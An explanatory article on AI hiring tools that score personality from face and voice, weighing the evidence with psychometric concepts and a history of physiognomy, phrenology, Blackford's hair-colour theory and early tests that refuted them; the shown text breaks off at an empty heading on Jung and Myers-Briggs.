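# Inferring personality from face and voice in hiring: physiognomy, personality types and the evidence

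## What the tools claim, and how such a claim is tested

Some employers screen job applicants with software that estimates personality from a photograph, facial movements or the sound of the voice. The software usually scores an automated video interview, which the candidate records alone. It gives each candidate scores for personality traits, the lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways, which psychologists measure on continuous scales. Vendors present these scores as a guide to who will do well in a job. The idea that outward signs reveal character is much older than computers. It also underlies physiognomy, the practice of judging character from fixed bodily features, above all the face. Psychologists have established methods for testing whether the software does any better.

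### From a recording to a score

A candidate for a management traineeship might open a link at home, switch on her camera and be asked to describe a long-term project she managed and how she kept it on schedule. She has up to three minutes to answer, and nobody is listening. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) used such a question in mock interviews with students to draw out conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, dependable and persistent. They also published how they processed the recordings, so their system is a good example.

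A speech-recognition program first transcribes the soundtrack. Other software counts the words, the words in each of about 70 dictionary categories (anxiety, for example) and the common one- and two-word phrases, and calculates the share of words longer than six letters. A separate program measures pitch, loudness, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and small irregularities in the voice. Another estimates the position of the head from the video, along with the strength of 19 facial action units, the standard codes for single visible movements such as raising the corners of the lips. A formula multiplies each of these measurements by a weight and adds up the products to give the candidate's conscientiousness score. The researchers obtained the weights by fitting the formula to interviews that people had already rated.

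Hickman and colleagues built three such formulas for conscientiousness, each from a different set of interviews. On average, the words accounted for 54% of the total weight, the voice 36% and the face 9%. In all three, candidates scored higher when they gave longer answers and used longer words, and lower when they used words of assent such as "OK" and "yes".

The recruiter sees none of this and may see only a few numbers. OCEAN-AI's *Solution of practical task 1*, a worked example for a software library, gives five decimal numbers for each video clip as a basis for ranking candidates. For one clip, all five are between 0.52 and 0.61.

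### Four inputs in one video

A video carries four kinds of information, and much of the argument about these tools goes wrong because people run them together.

Fixed facial features, such as the width of the jaw or the spacing of the eyes, stay the same throughout the interview, so a passport photograph shows them equally well. Facial movement, such as a smile or a frown, depends on the moment and the question. Reading passing states from facial movement is traditionally called pathognomy. Inferring a lasting trait from a passing smile also requires assuming that the person habitually smiles like that. The sound of the voice includes pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, regardless of what the candidate is talking about. A written transcript keeps only the words spoken.

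The technical design determines which of these can affect the score. Hickman and colleagues reduced the picture to movements and head position, so jaw width was not a direct input to their formula. Other systems feed whole video frames into a neural network, which can pick up bone structure, glasses or the bookcase behind the candidate along with the smile. A label such as "facial analysis" is not enough to tell which of these affect a system's score.

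Vendors also differ in what they analyze. Hirevue says its scored video assessments use the transcript and leave out facial expressions, appearance and tone of voice, while PMaps advertises the tracking of "micro-expressions, eye contact, and speech tone". Objections to face reading therefore don't apply to a product that scores only transcripts, and good results from such a product are not evidence that scoring faces works.

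The distinction matters in practice because most of the programs' accuracy seems to come from what applicants say. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) recorded 646 people in a simulated application for a management traineeship and asked trained psychologists to rate their personality from the answers. They compared how closely different programs could reproduce those ratings. On a five-point scale, the best text-only program had a mean squared error of 0.125 (lower is better), compared with 0.161 for the best picture-only program and 0.190 for the best sound-only program. Combining the sources reduced the error to 0.123, but with 130 people in the test group, a gain of 0.002 over text alone could easily be chance.

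### Software that interviews, and software that sorts CVs

Many products called "AI hiring" don't infer personality. Shen and Gao (2026), in *When algorithms evaluate people*, cite industry surveys in which the share of organisations using AI in hiring rose from 26% to 43% within a year. Those figures cover all uses of AI in hiring, so they don't show how many employers score faces or voices.

CV software compares a written record with a job description. An AI interviewer asks the questions and leaves the judgement to someone else. The largest experiment on the subject, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), studied this kind of interviewer. A recruiting firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and more of them started the job and stayed. Human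 recruiters made every hiring decision, using transcripts and audio (Chicago Booth Review, *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*). Jabarian and Henkel attribute the advantage to more consistent interviewing, which drew out more relevant information. The result is strong evidence for letting software ask the questions, but the experiment did not test whether software can detect conscientiousness in a voice.

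*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) treats the recorded interview and the AI assessment of the answers as two technologies, since an employer can adopt one without the other. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) gives a more general reason to keep such tasks separate. They have different inputs and consequences, and combining them under one "AI match score" makes it easy to claim too much.

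### The chain of claims

In a whitepaper on its video interviews, PMaps links the personality it reads from candidates' words, voices and gestures to "real on-the-job performance". Applied to face and voice, a promise of this kind contains four separate claims:

1. People have stable personality traits.
2. The traits show in the face or the voice.
3. Software can read them there.
4. The reading predicts performance at work.

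Each of these can be true while the next is false. Few psychologists would dispute that stable traits exist, and most work on these tools uses the Big Five, a model derived from statistical studies of how people describe themselves and others. Its traits are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Researchers often reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability. Zhang and colleagues used HEXACO, a closely related six-trait model that adds honesty-humility.

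Everybody has a position on each of these scales, just as everybody has a height. Marketing sometimes treats the traits instead as personality types, categories to which a person either belongs or does not. Zappyhire's *The New Way of Hiring* (2026), for example, offers to identify which of the five traits candidates "fall into".

Hickman and colleagues rely on the psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model, which names four conditions for judging a trait accurately. The trait must produce behaviour that is relevant to it, the behaviour must be available to the observer, the observer must detect it, and the observer must use it correctly. A conscientious person may pay every bill on the day it arrives, which is relevant behaviour, but no camera in a job interview will capture it. She may also speak in a measured tone, which the microphone will capture but which may have more to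 do with her upbringing than with her diligence.

Interviewers can make a trait easier to assess by choosing questions that bring it out. To assess conscientiousness, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to think of situations when their work or workspace was "not very organized" and to say how typical that was of them. This is a sensible approach, but it mainly elicits a verbal account of the candidate's habits. There is no obvious reason why such a question would make conscientiousness more visible in the face.

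### What a correlation means for one candidate

Most of the evidence on these claims consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Values in this field are usually modest. Hickman and colleagues cite a convention that treats a correlation between a psychological characteristic and a performance outcome as medium if it is between 0.10 and 0.23.

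A more tangible way to read r is to ask how often it puts people on the right side of the middle. Suppose that two measures, say a personality score and later job performance, are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and together they form an elliptical cloud on a graph. A person above the median on one is then above the median on the other with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where the arcsine is in radians.

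| Correlation r | Chance that a person above the median on one measure is above it on the other | Of 100 people above the median on one measure, number below it on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 47 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 44 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 37 |
| 0.65 | 73% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 14 |

The formula follows from geometry. With both measures in standard units, each median is zero and performance can be written as y = rx + √(1 − r²)·z, where x is the score and z stands for everything unrelated to the score. Since x and z are independent and normal, a person's point on a graph of one against the other is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. People with x above zero lie in one half of the graph, and people with y above zero lie in another half, rotated from the first by the angle arccos(r). The two halves overlap over an angle of π − arccos(r), which equals π/2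 + arcsin(r). Dividing this by π, the angle of a half circle, gives the probability.

At r = 0.2, if a recruiter keeps everyone who scores above the median, about 44 in every 100 of them will belong to the weaker half in performance, compared with 50 if the recruiter chose at random. An employer may still have good reason to want the tool. Hiring only the top tenth of a very large pool by score yields people who perform, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants, and that gain adds up over thousands of hires. For the individual candidate, however, the score remains close to a guess. Disagreements about whether a correlation of 0.2 is "useful" often depend on whether one takes the employer's or the candidate's point of view.

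Percentages of "accuracy" call for more caution. The OCEAN-AI example reports an average accuracy of 93%, which is one minus the average error of 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. If most people's true scores lie near the middle of the scale, a program that gave every candidate the same middling score could reach a similar figure without helping an employer choose between them.

### Reliability and validity

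Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same person the same score on different occasions or from different raters. If our candidate repeats the interview a fortnight later and her conscientiousness score falls from the top quarter of applicants to the bottom quarter, the score is not measuring a lasting trait. Hickman and colleagues ran a similar test with 99 students, who answered the same questions twice, about 16 days apart on average. The formulas fitted to interviewers' ratings gave scores that correlated between the two interviews at 0.65 for conscientiousness and 0.70 for extraversion, but at only 0.23 for emotional stability. For comparison, the researchers cite personality questionnaires whose scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.83 after six years.

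Anyone with a webcam can try a cruder version using the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, which computes Big Five scores from an image of the user's face. The scores shift when the user changes the lighting or puts on glasses, even though neither changes the user's personality.

Human judges have the same problem to varying degrees. In Zhang and colleagues' data, psychologists who had trained for nine hours reached a reliability of 0.75 for conscientiousness when they rated answers to the question designed to assess that trait. Professional recruiters who rated overall interview performance reached 0.38.

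In standard test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.23 can have a correlation of at most 0.48. High reliability does not show that a score measures the intended trait. A program that measured jaw width would return nearly the same figure every time, whether or not jaw width is related to diligence.

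Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same trait. To test it, an employer could compare candidates' video scores with self-reports, which are questionnaires they fill in about themselves, or with observer ratings by people who have watched them or know them. These measures often disagree with each other. In Hickman and colleagues' samples, self-reports of conscientiousness and the ratings of people who watched the interviews correlated at an average of 0.09. Zhang and colleagues, who used a targeted question and trained psychologists, found a correlation of 0.41. So it matters a great deal which measure a vendor has compared its scores with. Agreement with strangers who watched the same video may show only that the software reproduces their first impression, known as apparent personality. Agreement with information from outside the video is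 harder to achieve and is better evidence that the software measures the trait.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters, which for an employer is usually job performance. To test it, a call centre could score all its applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they used school and university results. Among the students in one sample, conscientiousness scores from two formulas developed on other people correlated with high-school grades at 0.11 and 0.21. By the formula above, a student with an above-median score would have above-median grades 54% to 57% of the time. The students reported their own grades, and school performance is different from job performance, so this is at best an early hint about how well the scores predict performance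 at work.

If a score is only weakly related to a trait, and the trait only weakly related to job performance, the score's relationship to performance is also likely to be weaker still. Suppose a score correlates at 0.4 with the trait, the trait correlates at 0.2 with performance, and the score has no other connection with performance. The score then correlates with performance at 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and correctly predicts whether someone will perform above or below the median 53% of the time.

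A score can do better than that if it is connected with performance in some other way, so a good result needs a second look. Fluent speakers may give longer answers, receive higher "conscientiousness" scores for them, and go on to sell more over the telephone. Fluency would then be a confound, a factor other than conscientiousness that produces the link between scores and sales. The score would help the employer predict sales, but it would be mislabelled, and a diligent applicant who speaks haltingly in her second language would be marked down on conscientiousness.

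## Physiognomy and its use in choosing employees

Physiognomists have always given reasons why the fixed features of the body should reveal character, and over the centuries those reasons have changed much more than the practice. They first relied on comparisons with animals, and later on the harmony of body and soul, the anatomy of the brain and the theory of evolution. In the 1910s, consultants in the United States sold the method to employers as a science. Psychologists tested the consultants' claims in the 1920s, using much the same methods that a careful employer would use to test interview software today.

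### Arguments from animals and from frowns

The oldest surviving treatise on physiognomy, the *Physiognomonica*, comes from Greece around 300 BC. It carries Aristotle's name, though a member of his school probably wrote it. Much of it argues by analogy. For example, it claims that a man with soft hair will be a coward, because deer, hares and sheep have soft coats and are timid, while lions and wild boars have coarse coats and are brave.

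Aristotle had been more careful. In the *Prior Analytics* he wrote that we could infer character from features if we granted that body and soul change together, that each disposition has its own bodily sign, and that we can tell which sign belongs to which disposition. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Aristotle thought lions were both brave and generous, so if they have two distinctive signs, one of them large paws, either sign might go with either quality. He proposed a form of controlled comparison, in which we look in another kind of animal for members that are brave but not generous and see which of the two signs they have.

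Later writers used pictures to compare people with animals. In 1586 the Italian scholar Giambattista della Porta used woodcuts of animals to illustrate human characters. In 1852 the American physician James Redfield published 330 engravings of such resemblances. He matched whole peoples with animals, including Germans with lions and Chinese with hogs, and by then the analogy served mainly to make racial insults seem scholarly.

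A second ancient argument was that features take the shape of their frequent use, so that a disagreeable person who is always frowning ends up with lowered eyebrows. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) traces this idea to the early writings. Leonardo da Vinci dismissed physiognomy as false but accepted this part of it, and thought that deep lines between the eyebrows marked a quick-tempered man. The argument has a mechanism, since skin that folds often enough does crease, but a good-tempered person who squints into the sun for years will develop the same lines.

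Physiognomists could also explain away wrong readings. One is said to have examined Socrates and pronounced him lustful, intemperate and prone to rages. Socrates' students accused the man of lying, but Socrates defended him, saying he had been born with those vices and had mastered them through discipline. This reasoning means that no behaviour can refute a reading, because a calm man judged to be violent can always be said to have conquered his nature.

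### Lavater and Lichtenberg

Johann Kaspar Lavater, a Swiss poet and pastor, made physiognomy fashionable again with essays he began publishing in 1772. French and English translations followed. The religious writer Hannah More complained that his books were selling at fifteen guineas a set in an age that boasted of having overcome superstition. Lavater held that moral and bodily beauty go together, so that virtue improves a face and vice spoils it. He looked for intellect mainly in the forehead, for moral feeling in the nose and cheeks, and for the appetites in the mouth and chin. He liked to work from silhouettes, which show only the outline of a head.

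Silhouettes suited Lavater because he had separated physiognomy, the reading of fixed features, from pathognomy, the reading of passing expressions. People can compose their expressions, and a hypocrite will take most care to do so when somebody is judging him. Lavater therefore looked for moral character in features that a person cannot control, such as the bridge of the nose. But a feature that is impossible to fake, like the length of a person's feet, may still indicate nothing about character.

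Lavater's harshest critic was Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, a Göttingen physicist whose severely curved spine gave him a personal stake in whether appearance reveals character. In a 1778 essay, Lichtenberg argued that illness, accident, climate, food and ancestry all mark an adult's face, along with any effect of character, and that an observer who sees only the combined result cannot separate the causes. He allowed that an expression repeated often enough may leave a trace, but thought the trace too mixed up with others to be read.

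Lichtenberg put more trust in pathognomy, the reading of expressions and movements, than in physiognomy. He argued that movements reflect what a person is feeling and doing at the time, that everyone learns to read them from infancy, and that conduct is better evidence of character than any facial feature. He wrote in a notebook that if people came to believe in Lavater's science, they would hang children before the children had done the deeds that deserve the gallows. Physiognomy attracts anyone who must choose among strangers because it offers a judgment of character without waiting to see how a person behaves.

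In 1831 Robert FitzRoy, captain of the naval survey ship *Beagle*, wanted a gentleman naturalist to share a long voyage with him. The candidate was Charles Darwin, then 22. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he later learned he had nearly been rejected because of the shape of his nose. FitzRoy was an ardent disciple of Lavater and doubted that a man with such a nose could have enough energy and determination for the voyage. He took Darwin anyway, and the two were at sea for nearly five years. Darwin thought FitzRoy was eventually satisfied that "my nose had spoken falsely".

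Darwin's case is weak evidence about whether noses reveal character, but it helps explain how an employer can keep believing in a worthless rule. If FitzRoy had rejected Darwin because of his nose, he would have sailed with someone else and had no reason to doubt Lavater. An employer who uses such a rule never sees how the people he rejects would have done, and most of those he accepts will do well enough that he keeps trusting it.

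### Skulls, composites and the criminal type

Around 1800, Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician, and his associate Johann Spurzheim gave the search for outward signs an anatomical basis with phrenology, the doctrine that character can be read from the bumps of the skull. Samuel Wells, an American phrenologist, wrote in 1867 that the brain is the organ of the mind, that the mind consists of about forty faculties, each with its own part of the brain, and that the larger the part, the stronger the faculty. A phrenologist must also assume that the skull follows the surface of the brain closely enough for fingers to detect a large part beneath.

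The first principle is true, and the second is partly true, since particular regions of the brain control movement and sensation. The rest proved wrong. Henry Link's *Employment psychology* (1919), a handbook on selecting workers, pointed out that physiologists had mapped areas of the brain, not bumps on the head, and that no scientist had found a brain area for initiative or willpower. Moss (1929), in *Applications of Psychology*, compared feeling a skull to judging a car's engine by its bonnet.

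Overall head size was a more reasonable candidate, and statisticians studied it thoroughly. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) compared Cambridge students' head measurements with their degrees, and also used a second large collection of data from schools. Karl Pearson's fuller report in 1906 put the correlation between head length and intelligence at a little over 0.1, which is barely better than a coin toss for judging one person. Link's handbook drew the practical conclusion for employers that any agreement between skull size and ability is too loose to apply to individual cases.

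Francis Galton, the English scientist who had started much of this measuring, tried in the late 1870s to photograph a criminal type. He exposed the portraits of several convicts one after another on the same plate, so that each contributed a fraction of the final image. The procedure is a way of taking an average. Suppose that every portrait consists of something common to the group, c, and a deviation peculiar to the man, d. The composite of n portraits is then

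c + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n.

If the deviations in n portraits are independent and have a typical size s, their typical size in the composite is s/√n. Combining sixteen portraits therefore reduces individual peculiarities to a quarter of their usual size, but leaves the features the men share at full strength. If there had been a criminal face, the composite should have shown it.

Galton found that his composite of violent criminals looked more respectable than any of the men in it. The features that made each man look villainous were particular to him and disappeared in the averaging. The experiment has a flaw, because blending also smooths the skin, which flatters any group of faces. A proper test would compare the composite with one made from law-abiding men of the same age and class. Even so, Galton made an honest attempt to find a criminal type and reported that he had not found one.

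When Cesare Lombroso, an Italian army doctor, opened the skull of Giuseppe Villella, a convicted thief from Calabria, he found a hollow at the back that reminded him of the skulls of apes. He concluded that born criminals are throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution and that their bodies show it. The marks he listed included large jaws, a low sloping forehead, high cheekbones, handle-shaped ears, long arms and a scanty beard. The list is so long that most people have at least one of them. A prison doctor who finds these marks in prisoners therefore can't tell whether they are linked to crime unless he examines people outside prison just as carefully.

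Charles Goring, an English prison doctor, made that comparison in *The English Convict* (1913). He and his colleagues measured about 3,000 convicts, and he compared the figures with those for university students, soldiers and other groups. The convicts were shorter and lighter on average, but he found no physical criminal type.

Such findings were slow to reach people whose job was to classify others. In 1898, British officials were looking for ways to identify "feeble-minded" schoolchildren who would not benefit from ordinary teaching. According to *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, the prompts for teachers included whether the child's appearance was "stupid or bright".

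### Katherine Blackford's law of colour

Katherine Blackford, an American physician, applied physiognomy to hiring. She proposed that firms take hiring away from foremen, who often chose men at the factory gate, and give it to a central department with observers trained in her method. The central department was a sensible idea, and firms later adopted it. *Analyzing Character* (Blackford and Newcomb, 1916) presented her method as a new science of judging men. According to its title page, the 1917 printing brought the total to 33,000 copies. Link noted with some regret that "many prominent and hard-headed business men" had accepted the method.

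Blackford sorted applicants by several visible features, of which colouring and profile became the best known. In a convex profile, the forehead slopes back, the nose stands out and the chin recedes. She thought people with this profile were quick, energetic and impatient. She thought those with a concave profile, which has a prominent forehead and chin and a flatter middle, were slow, patient and deliberate.

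The argument for colouring is more elaborate. Blackford (1916), in *Blondes and Brunets*, starts from a theory current at the time, that dark pigment protects the body against the short rays of sunlight. She reasons that fair people must therefore have evolved where there was little sun, in the fog of north-western Europe. Food and fuel were scarce there, and only the vigorous, bold and inventive survived. Dark people, in her account, evolved in warm countries, where they had plenty to eat and time for thought. Her whole argument depends on the next claim, that the differences she believes exist between white and black people also exist, "in proportionate degree", between blondes and brunettes of the white race.

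Blackford then applies this reasoning to individual applicants. She argues that blondes inherited good digestion from ancestors who needed large meals and strong circulation to keep warm. A man with good digestion, she says, is cheerful and hopeful, which leads him to take risks, and a man who takes risks loves variety and tires of what he has. Under what she calls the law of colour, normal blondes are always and everywhere dynamic, aggressive, domineering, speculative and changeable, while normal brunettes are conservative, submissive, cautious, patient and painstaking. She associates blondes with selling, advertising, promoting and organising, and brunettes with detail and specialisation, so an employer could conclude that blondes belonged in sales and brunettes in bookkeeping.

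Even if the whole evolutionary story were true, an employer could not infer boldness from fair hair. Parents pass on hair colour and temperament through different genes, and once two populations mix, the old association between unlinked genes halves with each generation of random mating. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of it remains. Havelock Ellis, whose essays on complexion Blackford quotes with approval, came close to seeing this problem. He held that the fair man is bold "not because he is fair" but because he comes from a bold stock. If so, a man's colouring indicates boldness only as far as it indicates his stock, and it was a poor guide to stock among the mixed population of an American city in 1916.

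The system also had ways to explain away counterexamples. It classed a timid, gloomy blonde as degenerate and blamed too much sunlight for damaging her nerves. It held that brunettes have more endurance, but that most athletes are blondes, even in endurance contests, because blondes love to win. The preface calls colouring an "infallible indication of character, as far as it goes", and adds that other features may modify the verdict.

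Blackford insists that neither colour is better than the other, shortly after claiming that stable government exists only in the hands, or under the influence, of white men. She derives every other claim in the book from this racial ranking. Some of its predictions could be checked. For example, she reported that strong light was already exhausting the white settlers of Texas, Arizona and California.

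### Psychologists test the claims

Link attacked the character analysts' reasoning. They argued, for example, that a fine skin indicates a fine mind, because the brain begins in the embryo as an ingrowth of the skin. Link concedes in *Employment psychology* that the embryology is correct, but a common origin does not make two organs work alike in the adult, and the argument uses "fine" in two different senses. Such criticism is useful only up to a point, because a rule with a silly justification may still work, and only testing can show whether it does.

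Donald Paterson and Katherine Ludgate tested Blackford's law of colour in *Blond and Brunette Traits* (1922). They asked 94 people each to pick two marked blondes and two marked brunettes from their acquaintances, and to say which traits on a list applied to each person. The list had 26 traits taken from Blackford's law, 12 supposedly blonde and 14 supposedly brunette. This produced descriptions of 187 people of each colouring. If the law held, the blondes should have received most of the blonde traits and the brunettes most of the brunette traits.

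The raters described blondes and brunettes in much the same way. They called roughly four-fifths of the blondes "positive", the first item on Blackford's blonde list, and said the same of a similar share of brunettes. Other traits also differed little between the groups, and the small differences did not match the two characters she described. The raters could see their friends' hair and may have heard what it was supposed to mean, an obvious weakness in the design. But this should have favored Blackford, since raters who shared the popular belief about fiery blondes and steady brunettes would have reported a difference even if none existed, and they reported hardly any.

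How small a difference could the study have missed? When about half of each group has a trait, the standard error of the difference between two percentages, each from 187 people, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/187 + 0.5 × 0.5/187) ≈ 0.052,

or about five percentage points. A true difference of five points on some single trait could easily have escaped notice. One of thirty or forty could not, and nothing less would justify a law that holds "always and everywhere".

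Glen Cleeton and Frederick Knight tested physical features other than colour in *Validity of Character Judgments Based on External Criteria* (1924). Their subjects were 30 students from two fraternities and a sorority, chosen because people who live together know one another well. Close associates rated each student on traits such as sound judgement, willpower, leadership and the ability to make friends. The researchers then used callipers to measure the students' heads and faces at the places where phrenologists and physiognomists said these traits show. Some correlations between the measurements and the ratings were positive and others negative, and their average was close to zero.

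With only 30 people, about one correlation in twenty will exceed 0.36 in either direction by chance, so a physiognomist could have picked out a few that looked impressive. The average over many measurements is stronger evidence, because most of the correlations should have been in the predicted direction if the traditional signs had been even moderately valid.

Cleeton and Knight added a second test that is closer to an interview. Some seventy strangers, many of them used to judging applicants, watched the students on a platform for a few minutes and rated them on the same traits. The strangers' pooled ratings were consistent with one another but had little to do with the ratings from housemates who knew the students. The students' appearance gave the strangers much the same impression, which later research would call apparent personality.

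Harry Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, had already distinguished agreement among judges from accuracy. In the experiments Rice describes in *Stereotypes* (1926), Hollingworth asked judges to grade photographs of strangers for traits such as intelligence, kindness, courage and deceitfulness. He first compared the spread of the gradings with the spread expected from chance, to test whether the judges agreed. He then compared rankings made from the photographs with the opinions of people who knew the sitters, as evidence of whether the judges were right. An employer who shows an applicant's photograph to three colleagues and finds that they all distrust the applicant has learned only that they agree. As Rice's title suggests, they probably agree because they grew up with the same stereotypes.

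Judgments of intelligence could be checked more strictly, because test scores did not depend on anyone's opinion. Donald Laird and Herman Remmers took photographs of ten college students, five men and five women, whose intelligence test scores they knew. Nearly 400 people ranked the photographs by intelligence. According to Moss, Laird concluded that the judges could have done as well with their eyes shut, and their own age, sex, education and intelligence made no difference to their accuracy.

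The experiment does not justify so strong a verdict. Four hundred judges are enough to establish very precisely how people see these ten faces, but ten faces are too few to rule out a weak or even a moderate link between looks and intelligence. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The study is still strong evidence against employers who are confident that they can see at a glance which applicant is bright.

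Blackford's defenders could still make one serious reply, which was that her method had not been tested. She had always said that no single feature settles a character and that the skill lies in combining them. The calliper measurements did not combine features, and the strangers in the audience had not taken her course. A fair test would have had her trained observers judge people whose characters were well known, and counted their successes. The nearest parallel that Moss reports concerns handwriting, where the experts also appealed to skill. Several professional graphologists tried to judge intelligence from handwriting samples and did no better than amateurs.

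Psychologists had a stake in this because they offered a rival product, the psychological test, which the preface to Hollingworth's *Vocational Psychology* (1916) presented as central to the new field's promise. But they published their methods and let others repeat the work. In their manual *Procedures in employment psychology* (1926), Walter Bingham and Max Freyd even told investigators that they could include Blackford's signs in their own trials. They warned, however, that sincere attempts by scientists had so far "uniformly failed" to find useful correlations between such signs and sound measures of character or ability.

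Research continued despite the warning. In 1927, the Personnel Journal published an article on ability and facial measurements by William Sheldon, who later became famous for a theory that derived temperament from body type. The warning also had little effect on hiring practice. Moss observed in 1929 that nearly all employers required applicants to send a photograph, and that people who laughed at palmists still expected to learn something about a person's mind from the shape of the face.

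### Expression psychology in the German army

Psychologists in Germany took up the study of expressive movement, which Lavater had set aside. Their expression psychology (*Ausdruckspsychologie*) assumed that character affects how a person makes every movement. If one man obeys an order stiffly and another with ease, the same difference should appear in their faces, gestures, handwriting and voices, which psychologists elsewhere were beginning to study by radio. Ludwig Klages, a philosopher best known for his work on handwriting, supplied much of the theory. Philipp Lersch, who had worked for the army's psychologists, published a detailed analysis of facial movement in *Gesicht und Seele* ("Face and Soul", 1932).

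The German army gave these ideas their largest trial. From 1927, officer candidates had to pass a psychological examination that lasted about two days. A board of officers, psychologists and a doctor asked each candidate about his life, set him intellectual problems, had him follow a series of orders on an obstacle course and watched him explain a task to a group of soldiers. In one test, he pulled on a spring whose handles gave him an electric current that grew stronger as he pulled. A hidden camera filmed his face, and the psychologists studied the film for signs of will and self-control. The examiners did not add up marks, because Max Simoneit, the scientific head of the army's psychological service, wanted a description of the whole man.

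This was a much better procedure than Blackford's. The examiners watched candidates do things, some of which resembled an officer's work, and several people discussed what they had seen. But the mixture of tests makes the procedure very hard to evaluate. Even if the board's verdicts did predict who would make a good officer, the intellectual problems or the quarter of an hour in front of the soldiers might explain that success, and the film of the grimace might have contributed nothing or done harm. To find out, the army would have had to score each part separately and compare the scores with later performance, but Simoneit's belief that a person is indivisible was an obstacle to this. The army would also have had to commission some of the men the board rejected, which armies are reluctant to do.

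The German air force and army closed their psychological services in 1942. By then the army was losing officers quickly, and replacing them mattered more than finding reasons to reject candidates. It turned to promoting soldiers who had already shown their ability at the front, and examining these men's expressions could add little to what was known about them. Many commanders had also resented giving psychologists a say in who joined the officer corps. No experiment led to the decision to close the services. The navy kept its psychologists until the end of the war.

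Britain set up its own officer selection boards in the same year and adopted the German idea of watching candidates at practical tasks over several days. The boards put candidates in leaderless groups to see who would take charge, but did not use the electric spring or film candidates' faces. Expression psychology continued at West German universities for some time after the war. A younger generation then asked whether two examiners would see the same character in the same face and whether the result predicted anything. They turned to standardised tests, for which these questions could be answered.

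### What the tests had settled

By about 1930 an employer had good reason to reject every specific rule the character analysts had sold. Researchers had compared hair colour, the proportions of the head and face, and skull size with independent evidence of character or ability, and found either no relation or one too weak for judging individuals. The experiments with strangers had also discredited the most common reason for believing such rules, that other people see the same thing in the same face.

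Employers could use aptitude tests instead. Moss describes a test of mechanical aptitude by L. J. O'Rourke, in which boys had to show that they knew which tools go together and how to use them. Among apprentices who scored above 240 points, 80% later received above-average ratings for efficiency, against 25% of those who scored lower. Physiognomists needed similar evidence that their judgments predicted success at work, but they never produced it.

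The early studies mostly examined single features, so they could have missed a pattern made up of many features that are each useless alone. They were also too small to detect weak effects. A researcher needs nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and Cleeton and Knight had 30.

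## Personality types and personality traits

Katherine Blackford treated blondes and brunettes as personality types, two kinds of people with different characters. The studies of the 1920s discredited the outward signs she used, but employers still needed a way to describe the character they hoped to find. Types remained the popular choice, though academic psychologists came to prefer traits.

Traits vary by degree, while types are separate categories. PsyPost, a psychology news site, compares true types to cats and dogs, which have no range of animals between them. If introverts and extraverts were separate types, their scores on a good questionnaire should cluster around two points, with few people in between. If extraversion is a trait, the scores should form one continuous spread, with most people near the middle.

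### Humours and body types

Greek physicians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC explained health by the balance of four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Galen, a Greek physician who worked in Rome in the second century AD, extended this kind of explanation to temperament, and later writers reduced temperament to four types. Sanguine people were cheerful, phlegmatic people calm, choleric people quick-tempered and melancholic people gloomy.

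People kept using the four characters after they gave up the theory of the fluids. In the nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt, a German founder of experimental psychology, placed them on two scales, the strength of a person's emotions and the speed at which they change. Choleric people have strong, fast-changing emotions, melancholic people strong and slow ones, sanguine people weak and fast ones, and phlegmatic people weak and slow ones. The four types are the corners of a square, and most people fall somewhere inside it.

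Ernst Kretschmer, a German psychiatrist, tied temperament to physique in *Körperbau und Charakter* ("Physique and Character", 1921). He distinguished thin, muscular and rounded ("pyknic") builds. He classed 58 of his 85 manic-depressive patients as pyknic, but only 2 of his 175 patients with schizophrenia. He then extended the idea to healthy people, expecting rounded people to be sociable and thin people reserved. Age probably explains much of the difference between the two groups of patients. Schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, manic-depressive patients tended to be older, and people put on weight in middle age. Kretschmer also judged build largely by eye, in patients whose diagnoses he knew.

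William Sheldon, the American psychologist who had written about facial measurements in 1927, replaced Kretschmer's categories with ratings. He used standardised photographs of about 4,000 college men to score each body from 1 to 7 for roundness (endomorphy), muscle (mesomorphy) and thinness (ectomorphy). In *The Varieties of Temperament* (1942), he reported that each build correlated at about 0.8 with a matching temperament in 200 young men. According to Sheldon, round men loved comfort and company, muscular men loved action and risk, and thin men loved privacy.

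Sheldon had rated both the bodies and the temperaments himself, so his expectations could have produced the agreement between them. Irvin Child (1950) compared Sheldon's ratings of Yale students' bodies with the students' own answers to a questionnaire. The correlations were in the predicted direction but below 0.4. These correlations don't show that build and temperament share a biological cause, since a muscular boy may enjoy games more because he wins them.

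### Jung, Myers-Briggs and DISC

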